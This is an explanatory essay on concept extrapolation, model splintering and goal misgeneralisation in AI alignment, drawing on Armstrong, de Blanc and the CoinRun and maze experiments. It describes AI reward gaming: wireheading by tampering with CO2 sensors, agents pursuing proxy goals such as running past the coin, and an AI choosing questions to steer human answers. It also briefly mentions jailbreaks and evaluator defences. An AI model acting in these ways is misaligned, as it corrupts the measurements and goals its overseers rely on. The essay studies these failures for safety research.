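# Concept extrapolation, goal misgeneralisation and changing preferences

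## Learning a goal from limited examples

Concept extrapolation, in research on artificial intelligence (AI), means taking a concept, a feature or a goal from the limited setting in which a system learned it and extending it to a wider setting while keeping its meaning. It is part of AI alignment, the field that looks for ways to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. It is needed because engineers seldom write out in full what they want a system to do. Instead, they collect examples or score behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it does well on the cases at hand. In *Concept Extrapolation*, an online collection of posts, the mathematician and philosopher Stuart Armstrong writes that "training data is always insufficient". The system eventually meets cases unlike those it was trained on, and its behaviour then depends on how it extends what it learned.

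### Rewards, policies and deployment

In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of animals, each labelled with the animal's name. In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by acting. It starts in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to that step. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this function as R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of possible states, A the set of possible actions and ℝ the real numbers. A chess program might get 1 for a move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training gradually changes the policy so that it collects more reward.

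Designers choose the reward function R, and training produces the policy. Training keeps changes that raised the reward, but it doesn't copy R into the policy. A policy can therefore earn the maximum reward without containing anything that corresponds to the designers' intended goal, as long as it behaved as intended in the situations where it was scored.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version that covers both kinds of learning. Training searches a family of functions f_θ for one that scores well on the training data, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the system. A classifier's function maps images to labels, and an agent's maps states, or histories of observations, to actions. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Because both score well, which one the engineers get depends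 on the system's *inductive bias* (its leaning towards some solutions over others before it sees any data) and on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

The difference between θ₁ and θ₂ would be harmless if the system only ever met more of the same. But after training comes deployment, when people put the system to use, and the situations it then meets usually differ from the training data. This is *distribution shift*. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it with probabilities. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and E the environment from which the data come. There is a shift between a source environment e_s and a target environment e_t when

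P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t).

This means that some combinations of input and answer are more common under one distribution than under the other. Training reduces the average error under the left-hand distribution, but that does not guarantee a low average error under the right-hand one.

### Wolves on snow, foxes on grass

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that shares its title with Armstrong's posts, gives a small example. One set of photographs shows wolves, always on snow, and another shows foxes, always on grass. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier that tells the two sets apart perfectly.

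If we consider only two features, the animal and the ground, the photographs cover two of the four possible combinations: a wolf on snow and a fox on grass. The classifier must also label a wolf on grass and a fox on snow. Each of these has two possible labels, so four different rules fit the photographs perfectly.

| Rule | Wolf on snow (seen) | Fox on grass (seen) | Wolf on grass (unseen) | Fox on snow (unseen) |
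|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | wolf | fox | wolf | fox |
| Go by the ground | wolf | fox | fox | wolf |
| "Fox" only for a fox on grass | wolf | fox | wolf | wolf |
| "Wolf" only for a wolf on snow | wolf | fox | fox | fox |

People clearly mean the rule in the top row, but they don't learn this from the photographs. A million more pictures of the same two kinds would rule out none of the four rules. One correctly labelled fox on snow would eliminate two of them, and one wolf on grass would then leave only the animal rule. Assuming only two features also greatly understates the problem. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 combinations, and if the photographs cover two of them, 2^1,022 rules fit.

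The link between wolves and snow is a *spurious correlation*, a non-causal statistical association that holds in the training data but changes elsewhere. Liu and colleagues distinguish content features, whose relation to the correct label stays the same in every environment, from environmental features, whose relation to it varies. Here the animal is a content feature and the ground is an environmental feature, because a wolf is still a wolf on any surface, while how often wolves appear with snow varies between environments.

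This also happens outside toy examples. Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images, until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains. Doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so the classifier was picking out patients who had already been diagnosed.

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way as labels. Suppose a drone earns reward whenever its camera films a wolf, and it trains only in winter, in a valley where every snowfield has wolves. Searching for wolves and searching for snow would both be good policies. Filming wolves is the *intended goal*, R, and filming snow is a *proxy goal*, R′. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a proxy goal as one that "incentivizes similar behavior to the intended goal" in training but not in new environments. An observer couldn't tell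 in winter which goal the drone's policy fits better, but it would be obvious in summer, when the wolves remain and the snow has melted.

### Why training tends to pick the simplest rule

Many rules fit the photographs, but training is more likely to produce some of them than others. Neural networks show a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. Training on the wolf and fox photographs is therefore likely to produce a snow detector, because telling white from green is much simpler than telling a wolf from a fox by its muzzle, ears and coat, from any angle and in any light.

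One explanation of the bias lies in the architecture of the networks. A network's parameters determine the function it computes, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. If so, drawing settings at random and keeping those that fit the data would mostly produce simple functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts that the probability of reaching a given function this way correlated well with the probability of reaching it by ordinary training.

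Another explanation is the order in which networks learn. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reviews evidence that networks trained this way first learn simple, roughly linear functions and then more complex ones. If the colour of the ground already accounts for every label, hardly any error remains to drive further training. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that the bias towards simple functions always holds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that it fades in some networks with unusually large initial weights, though practitioners do not typically use such settings.

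Most of the time the bias is welcome, since it keeps networks from memorising the noise in their data. It does damage when the simple rule is a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when to expect which, by treating learning as a problem of compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first transmits a rule, which takes L bits, and then uses the rule to encode the labels. A rule that predicts badly makes this second part longer, by an average of D bits per picture (formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's). The best rule is the one with the smallest total,

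L + N × D.

The sender pays L once, but pays D again for every picture. A crude rule is therefore the better bargain while pictures are few. A more complex and more accurate rule takes over once

N > (L_animal − L_ground) / (D_ground − D_animal).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the animal rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the ground rule but is never wrong. Suppose also that one picture in 20 breaks the pattern, with a wolf on grass or a fox on snow. The ground rule then needs about 0.29 extra bits per picture, so the animal rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,500 pictures. If only one picture in 100 is an exception, this takes about 12,400 pictures. If there are no exceptions, as in the original photographs, both rules predict equally well, and the ground rule's total description stays shorter however many pictures are added.

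Marty and colleagues think that more data, with a few exceptions mixed in, is not always safer. Given enough data, a network may move from the sound rule to a still more complex one that exploits peculiarities of each training environment, and such a rule may fail in a new environment. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks, and the networks moved from one feature to another as the compression account predicts. The account is still an idealisation. The length L depends on the learning algorithm, so a rule that people find simple may be complex for a network, and vice versa.

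### Four problems and a shared question

Anyone could have given the right answer for the wolf on grass, but sometimes the concept itself becomes unclear. If wolf–dog hybrids filled the valley, people would have to decide what "wolf" should now cover. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, in which features that always occurred together in one model of the world no longer do so in a newer one. Concept extrapolation is the proposed response, called *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal, a reward function or a preference.

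An agent may also learn the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it keeps its skills after a distribution shift but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal, like a drone that flies expertly to the nearest glacier. Shah and colleagues stress that this can happen even when every reward in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues point out that a skilful agent with the wrong goal may well be more dangerous than one whose skills fail, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states.

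So far the intended goal has been fixed, but people's preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that systems that recommend songs or videos alter what people do and, through that, what they like. An accurate record of someone's preferences last year may therefore not be enough to determine what would serve them today, and this is particularly awkward if the system itself helped cause the change.

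Developers also use a limited set of examples to train chatbots to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get the chatbot to answer such a request anyway. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still counted compliance with jailbreaks among common alignment failures. One proposed defence has a second language model, an *evaluator*, judge each prompt before the chatbot answers it. The resemblance to the wolves and snow example is looser here, because people who write jailbreaks deliberately look for cases the training examples didn't cover.

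When its instructions no longer settle what was meant, a system by default follows whatever rule it happened to learn in training, which will often be the simplest. It could instead stop and ask, act cautiously, or work out several readings of its goal before choosing among them. People can answer only so many questions, though, and asking works only if an answer exists. There is an answer for the wolf on grass, but there may not yet be one for the hybrids or for a person whose tastes are changing.

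### Where the ideas came from

Much of the work connecting these problems comes from Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. Armstrong was previously a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the OECD's profile *Stuart Armstrong* credits him with originating the value extrapolation approach. In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to determine both their preferences and how rationally they pursue them. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well, and only an added assumption decides between the two. According to Fortune (2023), Gorman met Armstrong at a talk he was giving on this subject, which led to their collaboration. Armstrong introduced model splintering in an online post in 2020.

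The idea of goal misgeneralisation came from other researchers. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then adopted the present name from Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Both groups' papers used the new name in 2022.

In February of that year Armstrong and Gorman launched Aligned AI, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Aligned AI* describes as a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation. By 1 March Armstrong was inviting questions about the company's belief that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". "Almost sufficient" is the harder part of this strong claim to defend, because it assumes that most other alignment problems reduce to this one.

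The same month, Franklin and Ashton, both at University College London, joined Gorman and Armstrong in calling for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches to alignment still treat human preferences as fixed targets. Armstrong and Gorman also proposed using a second model to defend ChatGPT against jailbreaks.

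## When the features that define a goal come apart

Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and the other signs of death came with it: the person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, but this definition would also have to change if they ever learned to repair or rebuild brains.

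The features behind the old definition no longer occurred together, which is called model splintering. If the concept is part of a goal, as it would be for an AI designed to prevent deaths, the goal no longer determines what the AI should do. This is called *value splintering*. Franklin and colleagues think nearly every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because such concepts are labels for collections of correlated features. They point out that much of parliaments' legal work is clarifying terms for new situations.

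Some concepts survive better than others. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told the host, Daniel Filan, that energy has a clear successor in relativity, while temperature has two successors. One is the quantity physicists define through energy and entropy, and the other is how hot a day feels. Honour survived much less well. It once covered reputation, rank, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, which people in honour cultures felt were a single thing. Armstrong wondered how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour.

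### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described the problem before Armstrong gave it its present name. De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

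De Blanc looks for a function φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and gives each new state the value of the old state it maps to. If U is the old goal, the new goal is U∘φ (apply φ first, then U). A program searches for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of a step there, translates that result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, also compares what each model predicts the agent will see, and tries to minimise the total mismatch. In the best of ten runs, the ends mapped to the ends and the new middle cell mapped about equally to the two old middle cells, so the agent goes to the right end.

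But the old goal could also have been to reach the fourth cell from the left, which was the right end of the short corridor. In the new corridor, that would mean stopping one step short of the end, which de Blanc grants is just about plausible. The method produces one translation without indicating that there was another. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Armstrong's formalism is designed to detect such second readings. It starts by defining a model M as three things:

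M = {F, E, Q}.

F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution, where Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment lies in E₁ given that it lies in E₂. In the ideal gas law, for example, Q gives the pressure once we know the other three features. A model doesn't have to describe reality perfectly, since Armstrong wants to compare one imperfect model with the next.

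A *refinement* M* = {F*, E*, Q*} covers at least the same environments as the old model and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes a subset E*₀ of the new environments E* back to the old ones, reaching every old environment at least once. For instance, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. "A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" is one environment in the old model but several in the new one, because that volume differs between nitrogen and oxygen. The map q drops this extra feature.

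Now let R be a reward function on the old model. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new features that agrees with R wherever q connects the two models:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

This is the same as de Blanc's U∘φ, except that it constrains R* only on the environments in E*₀. R* can take any value on other environments, so two refactorings may disagree there.

### Rubes, bleggs and red eggs

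Armstrong illustrates this with rubes and bleggs, the two kinds of object that a factory sorts in Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Disguised Queries*. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow.

Suppose a training room holds six rubes and four bleggs (the numbers are invented). The supervisor notices only colour and rewards an AI for the number of red objects. The AI also notices shape, texture and glow. Then five new objects arrive, all furred red eggs that don't glow.

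| Rule for the reward | Training room | With five red eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 6 | 11 |
| Count cubes | 6 | 6 |
| Count objects that don't glow | 6 | 11 |
| Half a point for red, half for a cube | 6 | 8.5 |
| One point for a cube, half for smooth, half for not glowing, minus one for red | 6 | 3.5 |

All five rules are refactorings of the supervisor's reward. So is any other weighted sum of the four features whose weights add up to one.

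New features alone don't splinter a goal. If every red object is a cube, the AI can track shape, or divide red into red and reddish purple, and still be sure of the count. The rules then differ only on objects that have probability zero. Even the last rule in the table, which subtracts a point for redness, still works in such a world. If the AI sees only that an object is red, Q implies that it is also a smooth, dark cube, and the rule gives it 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1.

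The differences matter when there are red eggs, especially if the AI can act. An agent with the first rule could raise its reward by painting the bleggs red, but doing so would earn it no reward under the second rule.

People can still work out the right answer here because they know what the sorting is for. If the factory wants palladium, a red egg full of vanadium shouldn't be sorted as a rube. The AI may not know this purpose, but it can at least discover that it has left its training conditions. Suppose that after training it learns to detect the metals, a feature that neither it nor the supervisor had noticed before. It then finds that every rube in the training room contained palladium, while many rubes outside contain vanadium.

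### Grue and the trouble with "simple"

Armstrong's preliminary definition was that a refinement splinters R if two refactorings of R disagree about any environment with a non-zero probability. By this definition, almost any change splinters every goal. Suppose the training data contains a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and one more ordinary rube turns up. One refactoring counts every red object, and another counts every red object except the new rube. Both match the training data but disagree about the new rube, so the goal has splintered. The same happens if the AI keeps watching the training room for a few extra seconds.

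The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about induction, using the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we can't tell from those observations alone whether to expect emeralds first examined later to be green or grue.

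Armstrong introduces the *natural refactoring* to exclude such rules. It must approximately match R where the models overlap and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. This excludes "every red object except that one" but keeps "red objects" and "cubes". A refinement then splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or if it has at least two that clearly disagree.

However, Armstrong doesn't define "simple" and admits that the wording is loose. What counts as simple depends on the features we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Similarly, a rule may be short if the new feature is temperature but clumsy if the new feature is divergence from a standard temperature. The simple rule may also be wrong. One reader of Armstrong's work imagined a manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display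 case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for simplicity removes exceptions like this.

Natural refactorings can also hide an ambiguity if the AI makes them one at a time. An AI that tracks only colour leaves the training room and naturally keeps counting red objects. When it later adds shape to its features, the natural refactoring is again to count red objects. But if it had compared its final model directly with the training room, it would have found that its goal could be to count either red objects or cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to check each new model against the original training environment.

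In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong measures the degree of splintering. In his example, an AI talks to people, who then click "happy" or "disappointed", and it earns reward for the "happy" clicks. It learns that people who click "happy" also smile. Either the clicks or the smiles could be the real goal, but the difference hardly matters while maximising one also maximises the other. It matters once some people smile and leave without clicking, or get bored and click at random.

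Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from R on the training data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to earn if it pursued r alone. The degree of splintering is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term is the weighted sum of what the AI could get by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is the most it could get from the weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles both have weight ½. One policy earns 10 smiles and 2 clicks, another earns 2 smiles and 10 clicks, and a compromise earns 7 of each. The first term is 10 and the second is 7, so the degree of splintering is 3. It would be 0 if a single policy could earn 10 of each. If the AI learns to fill in the survey itself, earning 100 clicks and no smiles, the degree rises to 5. A more capable AI can therefore splinter a goal that was safe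 for a weaker one. This is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no definition, but defining c(r) still requires a measure of complexity.

Filan pressed Armstrong on this in the interview, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. The blockchain keeps growing, so on most days it reaches a length nobody has seen before. Perhaps someone who has always wanted a high bank balance wants a low one once the blockchain passes a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but argued that only some of them are useful or acceptable. Armstrong also argued that the strange ones tend to cancel out, because for each rule under which a preference suddenly flips, there is another under which it becomes twice as strong.

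The cancelling depends on which rules we include and how we weight them. If a preference has strength 1, a flip makes it −1 and a doubling makes it 2, and these average ½. We would need a tripling instead of a doubling to bring the average back to 1. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the ordinary problem of induction and didn't want to rely too heavily on complexity to solve it. The other evidence offered was that human values don't generally reverse for no reason, and that most people would say they don't want theirs to. Using this evidence is sensible, but it requires the AI to know something about human preferences before it can tell which extrapolations are natural.

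### Keeping the background as it was

Training data give no guidance about anything that never varied. If an AI learns to tell happy people from sad people, it has no reason to avoid replacing them all with cheerful humanoid robots, since everyone in the data was human. Armstrong's answer is a *feature-preserving reward*, which penalises environments that would have been unusual in training. One version is

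R_τ(e) + α log Q(e),

where R_τ is the training reward and α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a happy human and a smiling robot both earn 1, that α is 0.1, and that Q gives them probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion. The human then scores about 0.77 and the robot about −1.07.

Armstrong's main version instead multiplies log Q by the gap between R_τ and its maximum. This seems worse, because the gap is zero when the training reward is at its maximum, so the penalty is also zero, however strange the environment is.

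Either way, Armstrong thinks the reward is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If the date is a feature, every moment after training is abnormal. The AI would also be penalised for people who lack a feature that everyone in the training set shared. An automatic taxi that copies good human drivers has the same problem. In its examples, the passengers always arrived alive, with their luggage, in a yellow car, so it has no reason to give their survival more weight than the car's colour.

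Designers could add robots to the training set as negative examples, or list features that may vary freely, such as the date. They could also allow some correlations between features to break. For example, a medical AI might learn from labelled examples that healthy people have both working digestion and an active brain, and then be allowed to concentrate on the brain. These changes would help, but deciding which features may vary requires much of the knowledge about human values that the penalty was meant to replace.

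### Maximising the measurement

Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose task is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. At first, lower readings mean less carbon dioxide. But if the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, it can lower the readings without reducing the carbon dioxide. This is *wireheading*, optimising the measurement instead of the thing measured.

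Wireheading fits the definition of splintering well, because "low readings" and "low concentration" both match the training reward but diverge once the AI can tamper with the readings. Here the AI's own abilities break the correlation, whereas the red eggs came from outside. Armstrong gives a similar example of an AI that must ensure the law is enforced. The law stays fixed during training, but a powerful AI might be able to change it. Armstrong suggests extra caution when the AI's own choices cause the split.

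Better training data may not help, because the designers compute the reward from the readings. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong accepted that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data, but hoped that the intended goal would be a close second. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, "make people happy" fits the data far more easily than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong called this a strong belief, not a proven result.

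Armstrong also gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough for designers to exclude it. The idea is that a wireheading AI takes control of the measuring device, a small part of the world, while the real goal concerns a much larger part. I'm less optimistic, because an engineer who repairs a broken sensor also changes the readings by acting on a small device. A formula would have to distinguish the repair from wireheading without any information about what the sensor is for.

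Defining a goal only in terms of the agent's own inputs avoids splintering but increases the incentive to wirehead. De Blanc notes that such a goal survives any change of model, because the agent has the same inputs afterwards. But designers care about the outside world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. If the carbon dioxide goal referred only to sensor readings, a revolution in atmospheric chemistry would not affect it, but the agent would have a reason to tamper with the readings.

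*Low impact agency* (2023) considers agents that should change the world as little as possible. Such an agent has to estimate its impact using its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to tamper with the model until its impact looks small. The concept of low impact may also splinter when the agent genuinely improves its model.

### When people have no answer either

In the examples of the sensors and the red eggs, the AI may be confused but people are not. Armstrong uses a story about an AI chief executive to show what happens when people are unsure too.

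A company trains an AI to maximise its share price, using examples of good and bad decisions. The AI avoids crude failures such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and personal assistants. It gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting. As the AI planned, the public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes permanently, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen well and are excellent at running their social media accounts.

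In the story, the share price no longer reflects the benefit to shareholders. This is surprising but manageable, because we could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the value of the lost shares. It is much harder to judge whether making the bears was wrong. They resemble pets in some ways and servants in others, and they contain human tissue. Armstrong would want to know more about their preferences and whether they can suffer, and could decide either way.

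More human feedback would help with the share price. But it may not settle the morality of the bears, because people's answers may depend on which analogy they think of first or how they heard the story. Armstrong concludes from this that there is not always a correct answer for the AI to find.

If we only want to describe the world, we can draw the boundary of "happiness" wherever it is most useful. But if happiness is the AI's goal and the definition leaves out people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, the AI may sacrifice their happiness to other ends. Armstrong's instinct is to include them and leave out a program that prints "I am happy" forever. Where instinct is unclear, Armstrong would turn to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have, such as wanting one's values to be consistent. If those are ambiguous too, the AI could accept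 several extrapolations and act cautiously across them.

The AI could also keep asking people, but a capable AI might know in advance which questions will lead them to one answer and which to the opposite. By choosing the question, it would come close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it. Designers could use examples labelled by people to train it to avoid manipulative questions, but a still more capable AI could predict and influence those labels too. Armstrong thinks that people would then have nothing left to teach it, and that it would have to extend their values by its own judgement.

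Armstrong is fairly hopeful about this because people's own extrapolations are seldom disastrous. A favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The example is encouraging, but we judge it by the values that the process produced, and people who had arrived at different values might be just as pleased with theirs.

### Armstrong's doubts and a narrower theorem

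Armstrong has revised the formalism more than once. An early technical post, *Model splintering formalism*, now opens with a note that a later post has mostly replaced it. Another version uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the relations between them, and connects the environments of two models through relations that preserve probability.

In the interview, Armstrong worried that the formalism may be too general. It can describe almost any change of model, so it is easy to invent toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Armstrong built it partly to be reassured that even the strangest changes would fit in one framework, and added, "whether it is useful except as a thinking tool, I don't know." Experiments would have to settle that. This seems right to me. The definitions make clear what a second reading of a goal is, but the hard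 decisions still depend on what counts as "simple".

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a firmer result about a narrower question. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that once we know the latent, knowing one observable gives no further information about the other. The question is when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

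Alice's latent must also be redundant, which means that she could work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. For example, two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either is enough, and given the temperature their detailed states are independent. If Alice's latent is redundant, Bob's must contain it, because everything that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so each of these must determine Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

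The theorem shows that some concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of model, without needing a measure of simplicity. But it applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions. The old concept of death looked redundant because either the heart or the brain was enough to tell whether someone had died. Surgery then changed what happens to people whose hearts stop, so anyone still using the old model would make different predictions from someone using a new one, and the theorem would no longer apply. Armstrong puts new theories and new situations on one continuum, from a revolution in physics to a car in an unfamiliar colour. The theorem is a reason to treat the two separately, because it can guarantee that a concept survives a better theory of the same observations, but not a change in the observations.

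## How a capable agent learns the wrong goal

An agent whose goal has become ambiguous still has to act. Sometimes it stops being competent at its task. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays skilful but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal, which can be worse.

CoinRun, a simple video game, can produce both failures. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it. When they changed the contrast of the images the agent received, its skills failed. When they moved the coin instead, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

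*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called the loss of skill a benign failure and the skilful pursuit of the wrong goal a malign one. A benign failure can still kill someone, for example when a self-driving car fails to brake.

### Two goals in training, one afterwards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact formal definition. Let E be the training environments, E′ the environments the agent meets later, and π the agent's policy. Let π^R be a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the intended goal R, and π^R′ one that does so under a proxy goal R′. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if, for some R′,

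π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R on E, but

π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R on E′.

In CoinRun, R is 1 for getting the coin and R′ is 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is at that end, the same behaviour maximises both rewards.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights for Alice by searching for weights on cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice's real weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant settles on +1, −5 and +2. The table shows scores for one of Alice's past choices and an invented new one.

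| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights select the flight Alice took, because both penalise stops heavily. When neither new flight has a stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

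The ≈ signs have no threshold, so the definition leaves open how far an agent must stray before its goal counts as misgeneralised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a similar objection to Langosco and colleagues' own definition, which requires the agent to be goal-directed and to earn low reward. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally, but they don't specify how low the reward must be. This hardly matters for an agent that runs straight past the coin, but it would for one whose proxy goal still earned most of the intended reward.

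### Coins, cheese and keys

Researchers had discussed this kind of failure since at least 2016, but nobody had deliberately produced it in a deep reinforcement learning agent until *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper. The team used games that generate new levels automatically, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. By default, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

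They also varied the training in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels, then tested each agent with the coin always at random. The more varied the training, the less often the agent ran past the coin to the end. Adam Shimi, commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the team's online post about the work, read their graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to a third. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, and suggested that a few odd levels may have taught them that there was more to the task than running right, but not how to do it. If so, a little variety replaces some misgeneralisation with incompetence before it produces the intended behaviour.

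The agent collects many coins, but evidently by bumping into them, so this doesn't show that it has half learned the goal. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random levels. A crude script that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and later raised the agent's figure with a method that constructs both candidate goals. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent's rewards hardly changed. They also found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

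The maze game gave a similar result. In training, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. Both results might only reflect how easy it is to learn to head in one direction, so the team built another maze in which no position was special. The agent learned to find a yellow gem placed at random. When it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. As with the red eggs in the factory, whether this is misgeneralisation depends on what the designers wanted. It is if they wanted the agent to collect gems, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow objects.

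In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours. Shape usually had more influence than colour on what the agents pursued later. Colour therefore doesn't always dominate, and a designer can't assume that a result from one maze will hold in another.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. With four keys and eight chests, for example, an agent that collects every key and opens chests along the way does very well. The test levels reversed the ratio. With eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally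 it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Here the proxy goal was a means to the reward and only roughly matched it in training. Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it is simpler, easier to predict or rewarded more often than the intended goal. They compare this with human evolution, which gave us a taste for calorie-rich food that served our ancestors well but now often leads to obesity.

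### A definition without rewards

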